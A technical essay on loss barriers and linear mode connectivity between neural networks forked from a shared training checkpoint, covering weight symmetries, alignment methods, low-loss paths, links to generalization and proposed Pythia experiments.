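Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a loss barrier between them. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value of a number x. The first neuron multiplies x by 1 and the second multiplies it by −1. Each neuron replaces a negative result with zero, and the network outputs their sum. Swapping the neurons changes the input weights from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1 without changing the output. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks gives input weights of 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x.

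Permutation symmetry means that a layer's n hidden neurons can be reordered in n! ways without changing the function the network computes. Each feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M has 3,072 hidden neurons.

Attention layers also have continuous symmetries. An attention head scores pairs of tokens using a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and in the basic design the scores depend only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K M⁻ᵀ leaves that product unchanged. In one dimension, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 give a product of 6, and so do −2 and −3. Averaging these two heads sets both weights to zero. The matrices that produce a head's output have the same freedom. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that rotary position encoding, which Pythia applies to part of each head, greatly reduces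 the freedom in the queries and keys. In that part, M can only rotate and scale pairs of dimensions.

Another symmetry involves the whole network. Every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to a shared vector called the residual stream. After slightly rewriting the normalization layers, one can rotate this vector and adjust every layer to match without changing the function the network computes.

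Relabelling of this kind is less likely between siblings than between independent runs. Siblings inherit the same neurons in the same places, so two neurons would have to swap roles after the fork, which would usually mean unlearning something useful. But at a very early fork, many neurons have no settled role yet, and two siblings could learn the same feature in different neurons. The continuous symmetries also allow gradual drift. The loss on every batch is constant along these directions, so plain gradient descent barely moves along them, but Adam can because it rescales each weight's update separately.

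The limited evidence from models with a shared ancestor suggests that neuron reordering is not the main cause of their barriers. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, some of which had large barriers between them. A matching algorithm run on the neurons within each head left every neuron in place. Matching also failed to reduce the barriers between perturbed ResNet-20 copies. However, neither search covered the continuous symmetries of attention.

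### How far alignment lowers a barrier

Alignment methods search for the relabelling of one model that best fits the other. Weight matching does this using only the weights. Learned matching starts from that solution, then trains the transformations to lower the loss of mixtures of the two models. The transformations don't change the function that either model computes.

The first row below comes from *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025), which aligned two independently trained six-layer GPT-2-style models. The other rows come from *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, which trained transformations for both models rather than just one of them. Barriers are in nats per token.

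| Models | Evaluation text | No alignment | Weight matching | Best learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 6 layers | BookCorpus | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia-160M | WikiText | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | WikiText | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | WikiText | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | WikiText | 3.74 | not given | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | WikiText | 8.10 | not given | 1.53 |

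Theus and colleagues also tried learned matching on the GPT-2-style models with only reorderings allowed in the residual stream, and the barrier stayed at 1.58. Allowing rotations lowered it to 0.41. In vision transformers, the full method removed the barrier completely.

The table also shows why a failed alignment proves little. The quantity of interest is the lowest barrier over all function-preserving transformations π:

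aligned barrier = min over π of barrier(A, π(B))

Any search over reorderings gives a barrier at or above this minimum. Finding the best reordering exactly is computationally intractable (NP-hard), so every practical method is approximate. Weight matching alone left a barrier of about 6 nats between two Pythia-160M models, but learned matching reduced it to 0.18 nats. The failure to align the ResNet-20 copies is therefore weak evidence, because that attempt also relied on weight matching.

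The low aligned barriers also need cautious interpretation, because the Pythia alignments were trained and tested on WikiText. For Pythia-1B, perplexity was about 17.7 at both ends of the aligned line, 13.0 a tenth of the way along it and 22.3 at the midpoint. Mixtures near the ends beat both original models, probably because the alignment had adapted them to WikiText. The published barrier is the rise in loss from the endpoints to the midpoint, which is 0.23 nats, but the rise from the low point near the end is 0.54 nats. Benchmark scores also show that alignment removes much, but not all, of the damage done by averaging. On SciQ, a set of science questions, an original 1B model scored 84%, the plain mixture 36% and the aligned mixture 64%.

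Each Pythia pair consists of the standard and deduplicated models of one size. The unaligned barriers of 4 to 6 nats show that the two models' weights are not nearly identical. If the two versions share initial weights, these barriers would be early evidence that Pythia is not stable from initialization, at least when the training text itself differs.

An experimenter could apply learned matching to siblings at modest cost, since the smaller Pythia models took several hours to a day on a single GPU. Two precautions would make the result easier to interpret:

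1. Relabel a copy of one sibling with a known random reordering and rotation, and check that the method can undo it. If it can't, its failure on real siblings means very little.
2. Train the alignment on text from the pretraining mixture and measure the barrier on different text.

Even then, a lower barrier after alignment would not prove that relabelling had caused the original barrier, because the method trains the transformations to lower the loss of the mixtures. Checking how much the transformations change the weights would help.

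Comparing two siblings' predictions is a more direct test of whether they compute different functions. If they differed only by relabelling, they would give the same probabilities for every text, apart from rounding. Real siblings almost certainly won't, since even siblings from the latest byte-level forks clearly disagreed. It is harder to tell whether siblings with a barrier differ more than siblings without one. In the unpruned image networks that Frankle and colleagues studied, they did not.

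### Are the siblings in isolated minima?

A loss barrier between siblings shows only that loss rises along the straight line between them. Another route always exists, back through the first sibling's training to the fork and then forward through the second's. Apart from small bumps and any spikes, loss on this route stays at or below the parent's loss at the fork. Suppose the parent's loss was 3.10 at the fork, both siblings finished at 2.80, and the straight-line barrier was 0.50. Loss on the route through the parent would rise by only about 0.30.

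Many trained networks are connected by routes with much lower loss than the straight line between them, even when they share no ancestor. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) find such routes in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* by moving one network towards the other in small steps, usually a few layers at a time. After each step they rescale the weights, because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them, and train briefly to lower the loss again. Along the route between two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the training loss never exceeded 0.006, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. The method also worked for several newer designs, including a small transformer for images, without reordering any neurons.

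Tian and colleagues also weaken some of the older evidence for curved paths. When they reran a well-known 2018 method four times, the highest training loss along the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. They also found that a bug in another method's code had restricted its tests to networks that were already close together.

Later work extended the new method beyond ordinary image classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, used a version of it to connect independently trained image generators, and also models that match images with captions. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applied it to models that add numbers modulo 97. The loss stayed below 0.0015 along the path, with little variation over ten repeats. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026)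 found clear barriers on straight lines between solutions, and curves that avoided them.

The closest evidence for language model pretraining comes from Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters on roughly a billion tokens from each of five text collections. After alignment, the straight-line barrier between independently trained AdamW models was 0.26 to 0.45 nats. Replacing the line with two straight segments that met at a third, trainable set of weights cut the barriers to between 0.04 and 0.06 nats. The path ends at an aligned copy of the second model, so it doesn't by itself connect the two original sets of weights. Siblings may need little or no alignment, so an experimenter could skip that step and train only the third set of weights.

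Isolated solutions are still possible in principle. Zhang and colleagues constructed a problem for a network with two hidden neurons in which AdamW and Muon, a newer optimizer, favour solutions in separate zero-loss regions. Any path between those regions must reach a squared-error loss of at least ½. They also proved that in sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the solutions that satisfy a single optimizer's constraints form one connected set. Their GPT-2-style models behaved more like the wide networks, since the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 along a path between an AdamW model and a Muon model.

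A loss barrier between large siblings is poor evidence that either is isolated, because a curved path of low loss may still connect them. But the existence of such a path does not mean that ordinary training would follow it. Juneja and colleagues easily found curves of nearly constant loss between BERT models that had a barrier on the straight line between them. Yet when they tracked fine-tuning on another task, models well inside one linearly connected group moved further into it as training continued.

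### Do the siblings generalize differently?

The best evidence that barriers can track differences in generalization also comes from Juneja and colleagues. They compared 100 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in data order and in the initial weights of the final classification layer, so they are close to siblings.

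The researchers sorted the models into two groups, the smaller with 12 models, according to the barriers between them. They measured these with the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models. The groups had almost the same average accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions, at 84.4% and 83.9%. They differed on a diagnostic set of pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", which share all their words but do not imply each other. The larger group got 30.1% of these right and the smaller group 9.6%. Both groups mostly used the shortcut of matching words, but the smaller group relied on it much more.

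The link is less clear elsewhere in the same study:

- On a task of recognizing duplicate questions, the groups scored 0.436 and 0.424 on the diagnostic set, a much smaller difference.
- On judging whether sentences are grammatical, a single model out of 48 was separated from the rest by barriers, and it generalized better than the others.
- RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining, had barriers of about the same size on MNLI but no clear groups.

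The ordinary loss barrier correlated less strongly with diagnostic accuracy on MNLI than the convexity gap did, while distance between the weights separated the groups very well. The barrier may therefore be a sign of a broader separation between the models rather than the feature that best predicts how they generalize.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, conjecture more generally that two models are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after allowing for symmetries. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact. In the abstract they describe the conjecture as demonstrated, but they prove it only for a simplified network with one hidden layer.

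The experiments added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, placed so that its position indicated the correct class. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while networks trained without it used the picture. There was a loss barrier on the straight line between the two kinds of network, even after neuron matching, though a curved path could connect them. Because these networks were trained to use different mechanisms, the comparison shows that different mechanisms can come with a barrier. It does not show that a barrier implies different mechanisms, which the conjecture requires.

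A second experiment is closer to forking. Lubana and colleagues took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. In most cases, small and medium learning rates left a network connected to its parent and still dependent on the box, whereas a large one produced a barrier and a network that no longer depended on it. They then designed a fine-tuning method to create a barrier. In one test, they kept the box but replaced the picture with one from another class. A network fine-tuned the ordinary way gave the answer indicated by the box 83% of the time, compared with 9%, about chance, for one trained with the new method. However, the new method also directly trains the network to treat images with and without the box alike, so the difference can't be attributed to the barrier alone.

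Neither study shows what to expect from pretraining siblings. Both used classification tasks with a known shortcut and a test designed to detect it. Pretraining loss averages over many kinds of text and many skills, so a barrier could come from general damage to the averaged model even if the siblings use the same strategy. The image networks that relied on different cues had also trained on different data, while siblings in the main forking experiment train on the same text in different orders.

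Independent pretraining runs also suggest that a high barrier doesn't always mean an important difference in generalization. GPT-2 runs with different seeds had high barriers between them, yet most PolyPythias runs developed similarly across seeds. If every high barrier meant such a difference, these differences should be much easier to see, although ordinary benchmarks can miss some of them.

The BERT experiment suggests a direct test for pretraining. An experimenter could train ten siblings from one early fork, measure the barriers between all 45 pairs, and look for groups before testing any behaviour. The experimenter should also choose the diagnostic tests in advance, for example grammar questions with misleading nearby words, or refusal rates after identical fine-tuning. If the groups differ more than randomly chosen groups of the same sizes, the barriers carry information about generalization.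 The group sizes limit how convincing this can be. There are 126 ways to split ten siblings into two groups of five, so a perfect result would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. If only one sibling stands apart, that figure rises to 10%, and the experimenter would need more siblings.

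## What would a missing loss barrier establish?

If siblings forked at step 16,000 of a Pythia run finish with no barrier above the chosen threshold, the noise they trained with did not move training out of one linearly connected region over the horizon tested. As with a barrier, the result holds only for that parent, training recipe and evaluation text. One clear barrier proves that siblings can separate, but finding none, even across many pairs, does not rule out that they would have separated in a harder test.

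Flat loss along the lines between pairs doesn't quite establish a single region either, because the loss could still be higher in the middle of three siblings. Yunis (2026) tested for this in small networks in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a thesis that includes a 2022 paper by Yunis and colleagues. The researchers forked one parent into many siblings and evaluated random mixtures of all the siblings' weights. For forks after an early point in training, nearly every mixture had a lower training loss than the closest sibling, while random changes to a sibling's weights almost always raised the loss. The siblings also spread out in as many independent directions as their number allowed, in one case with more than 300 siblings. A language model experiment can run a simple version of this check by evaluating the average of all three siblings at a fork.

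Yunis also measured the barrier at a range of fork points in larger networks. The models studied include a 12-layer transformer based on Pythia-160M and trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the GPT-2 measurement in *Learned, Then Lost* is probably not the only published barrier between language model siblings. But one pass over WikiText-103 takes only about 200 steps at the batch size used, so training probably repeated the text many times, as image network training does with its images. No one seems to have published a similar series of forks for single-pass pretraining.

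### Would a harder test have separated the siblings?

The simplest explanation for a missing barrier is a bug. If the new seed never reaches the data loader, both siblings train on the same batches and only hardware noise separates them. Comparing the siblings' first few batches after the fork shows whether this happened.

Siblings can also lack a barrier simply because they have barely moved apart, since even a rugged loss surface looks smooth over a short enough distance. The experimenter should therefore compare the distance between the siblings with the distance each has moved since the fork. In the small networks that Yunis studied, these distances were of the same order of magnitude. For a stricter check, the experimenter can move one sibling's weights in a random direction, by half the distance to the other sibling in each layer. If the loss rises clearly there but not at the midpoint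 between the siblings, closeness alone does not explain the missing barrier.

A barrier may be missing because the forked runs trained for too few steps. If an early fork produces a barrier within the same horizon, then that horizon can be long enough. But differences may grow more slowly at later forks, so the horizon test described earlier is still needed.

**Too low a learning rate.** The control is the crossed design described earlier, which swaps the learning rates of early and late forks.

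**The perturbation may have been too weak.** Kwok and colleagues found that networks stable to ordinary training noise still separate after larger perturbations. Yunis added random perturbations of increasing size to networks that would otherwise have finished without a barrier, and the barrier returned. If a fork shows no barrier, an experimenter can therefore perturb one copy by increasing amounts until a barrier appears at the end of training. The size needed measures how stable the state is. Finding a barrier also shows that the chosen horizon, learning rate and evaluation can reveal a separation.

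A large perturbation could create a barrier before any training, so the experimenter should also measure the loss along the line between the two models right after applying it. For siblings with different data orders, smaller batches strengthen the treatment, because cutting the batch size to a quarter roughly doubles the noise in each gradient.

A barrier could also be missing because training on the same text after the fork pulls models together, whatever their history. Yunis tested this by taking copies from different parents at the same step and training them with the same data order from then on. The copies still had a barrier between them, so the shared history before the fork was essential. PolyPythias has the parents needed to repeat this control.

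### How rare could a barrier still be?

Even a sensitive test can miss a rare event. Suppose a fraction p of sibling pairs would end with a barrier, and the experimenter tests one pair from each of n independent parents. The chance of seeing no barrier is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

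| Independent parents, one pair each | Upper bound, exact | Upper bound, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Ten flat lines from ten parents are therefore compatible with a barrier in as many as a quarter of all pairs. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 parents, and PolyPythias has only ten at each size. At 160M, training 49 more parents to step 8,000 and then two 6,000-step siblings from each of the 59 would take about 7,900 A100-hours, or $11,000 at the prices used earlier. A funded project could afford that, but it would be worthwhile only if rare separations matter to its question.

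Extra siblings from one parent cannot replace extra parents here. Ten siblings form 45 pairs, but those pairs are not independent, so they do not lower the bound to 3/45.

*Learned, Then Lost* shows how much a null result can leave open. Models that had seen the true account of a drummer initially predicted it 0.044 nats per token better. By the end of training, the estimated advantage was −0.009, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect. But they could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.079 nats, almost twice the original advantage. The reported figures imply a 95% interval for the final advantage of about −0.07 to 0.05, which just includes the original 0.044. The evidence of forgetting is much stronger for the invented account, where the advantage began at 0.039 and the smallest reliably detectable effect was 0.025. A study that finds no barrier should likewise report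 the smallest barrier it could have reliably detected.

### Did the noise ever matter?

If the controls all work and there is still no barrier at any fork, even at step 0, it would be misleading to say that the run committed to a basin partway through, since noise never seems to have affected which basin it ended up in.

The "golden path" hypothesis that Vyas and colleagues propose for single-pass training offers one reason to expect this. They begin with a quadratic loss, L(w) = wᵀHw. With learning rate η and random noise ξ that averages to zero, each training step is

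w ← w − η(2Hw + ξ)

Averaging over the noise gives

E[w] ← (I − 2ηH)E[w]

This is the path that training would follow without noise. Noise scatters individual runs around the path and raises their expected loss, but it does not change where they end up on average. But a quadratic bowl has only one basin, so this proof does not show how noise affects which basin a neural network ends up in.

Their evidence for real networks comes from loss curves and predictions. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2-small on batches of 64 sequences and then switched to batches of 512, which are less noisy. They compared its predictions with those of a model trained on large batches throughout, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. At equal loss, the two models were about as far apart as two large-batch models with different initial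 weights, so the early noise left no extra difference that this measure could detect.

But this is a loose standard for following the same path, because independent runs can meet it and still end in different basins, as the GPT-2 models with different seeds did. The hypothesis as tested allows barriers between siblings forked early, and only a stronger version about weights would predict that siblings never have one. Vyas and colleagues reject only the naive form of that version, partly because neurons can be reordered, and think a more careful form could hold. Siblings are a good test of it because reordering is less likely between them.

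The pattern across fork points can separate the two readings:

- If siblings forked at or near step 0 have a barrier and later ones do not, noise mattered at first and then stopped affecting the basin. The run committed, even if the change was gradual.
- If siblings forked at step 0 have no barrier but models with different initial weights do, the initial weights had already determined the region. This is how LeNet behaved.

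If the loss is flat along every interpolation line, an experiment whose earliest fork is at step 2,000 cannot distinguish these cases. For Pythia-160M, the step-0 comparison only requires interpolating between public models. If there is no barrier between those models, repeating the fork with smaller batches would test whether stronger gradient noise can separate them.

In the existing GPT-2 result, changing one sequence at step 200 led to a loss barrier of about 0.15 nats. This counts against the idea that noise never matters, at least at a strict threshold.

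Measurements of the parent alone probably can't replace early forks. Yunis tracked the ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is negative when the loss curves downwards in some direction. Yunis also tracked how often the midpoint between two possible next steps had a lower loss than the two steps did on average. Neither measure changed distinctly when siblings became connected.

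### The same region can contain different behaviour

The barrier is calculated from average loss, and models that make very different predictions can have the same average loss. In an invented example, a model has one weight x, and the text is half code and half news. The loss is ½(x − 1)² on code and ½(x + 1)² on news. Two siblings finish at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5.

| Weight | Loss on code | Loss on news | Average loss |
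|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| 0 (midpoint) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −0.5 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

There is no barrier, and the averaged model is better overall than either sibling, but one sibling is much better at code and the other at news.

Averaging the loss over all tokens can also hide a barrier that affects only some of them. If the loss at the midpoint rises by 0.5 nats on 1% of tokens and stays flat on the rest, the average rises by only 0.005 nats, well below a threshold of 0.02. Measuring the barrier separately on code, mathematics and different languages would help reveal such cases.

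Yunis found that siblings in the same region can differ on individual examples. For image networks that had not fitted their training data perfectly, the researchers counted the images that every sibling in a region classified correctly. This shared set was substantially smaller than the siblings' accuracy would suggest, and the set shared across regions was smaller still. The gap rules out identical predictions, but its size is hard to interpret because it grows with the number of siblings. For example, ten models that are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, would all be right on only 35% of images.

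Frankle and colleagues give a clearer measure of how much pairs disagree. In a heavily pruned ResNet-20, siblings forked at initialization had a barrier between them and classified about 1,100 of 10,000 test images differently. Siblings from a later, stable fork had no barrier and differed on about 350. Unlike in the unpruned networks, then, siblings without a barrier agreed more closely. Even so, their disagreement was about a fifth of the maximum possible for two models of their accuracy. Kwok and colleagues also found that networks with no barrier between them differed in their internal representations.

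Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, measured the loss along the straight line between the initial and final weights of image classifiers and found that its shape did not reliably predict test accuracy. The loss fell steadily both when they pretrained on another dataset, which improved accuracy, and when they trained on fewer images, which reduced it. When they trained ResNet-18 at three constant learning rates, the most accurate network was the only one whose loss did not fall steadily along the line.

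These lines join two stages of one run, so the result does not directly apply to siblings, but it is still a reason not to treat a flat line as evidence of good training. Vlaar and Frankle also changed one block of layers at a time, keeping the others at their final values, and found barriers for some blocks even when the whole-network line had none. An experimenter could do the same with siblings by gradually replacing one layer of the first model with the matching layer of the second.

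Curvature can also rise where the loss is flat. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* interprets this rise as evidence that curvature helps confine a network to one part of the landscape late in training.

To show that siblings behave the same, a study should therefore compare their predictions token by token and directly test any particular behaviour of interest. Whether siblings without a barrier generalize more alike than siblings with one is a separate question, and the evidence discussed above is mixed.

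### Reordered text, new text and new objectives

A run that has committed with respect to data order may still move to another region when the text or the training objective changes, as the fine-tuning results for OLMo-1B and MultiBERT suggested. Unlike those language models, the ResNet-50 image networks that Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned were generally more stable when they started from later checkpoints. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were also more stable than those trained and fine-tuned in the reverse order.

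Some evidence also suggests that language models can stay in one region when the training method changes. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared two ways of training language models further on a sequence of tasks. Evolution strategies try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researchers found no significant barrier between the two models at any stage, and mixtures of their weights often matched or beat both. However, they measured accuracy at only three points between the models, so they could have missed a narrow barrier or a rise in loss that left the answers unchanged.

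At a fork that has passed the data-order test, two further comparisons would show how far the commitment extends:

1. Train two siblings on the same new text or task, in different orders. A barrier between them means that the order of the new training can still affect the basin.
2. Train one sibling on the new text or task and the other on the original text. A barrier here means that the new training has left the original region.

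For the second comparison, the experimenter should measure the loss on both kinds of text, because it may be flat along the line for one and not for the other. The learning rate also needs to match, since a high enough rate could push a model out of almost any region.

### Reading the pattern across fork points

The table assumes that the forks run from step 0 to late in training and that all siblings have the same horizon and cooldown.

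| Where barriers appear | Most likely reading | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| At every fork | The run had not committed to a basin by the last fork tested, or a fault such as a bad optimizer restart is separating the siblings. | Rerun two exact copies with deterministic settings. If they stay identical, check the optimizer state and then fork closer to the end of training. |
| At no fork, including step 0 | The initial weights had already determined the region, or the test was too weak to separate the siblings. | Check that models with different initial weights have a barrier. Then repeat the step-0 fork with a longer horizon and smaller batches. |
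| Only at early forks | The run committed with respect to data order, somewhere between the last fork with a barrier and the first without one. | Add forks inside that interval, retrain late siblings at the early learning rate, and repeat with other parents. |
| At irregular points | Barriers may be close to the threshold or occur only in some pairs, or a loss spike may have made the run unstable again. | Repeat the inconsistent forks with more siblings and evaluation text, inspect the loss curves for spikes, and replace bisection with evenly spaced forks. |
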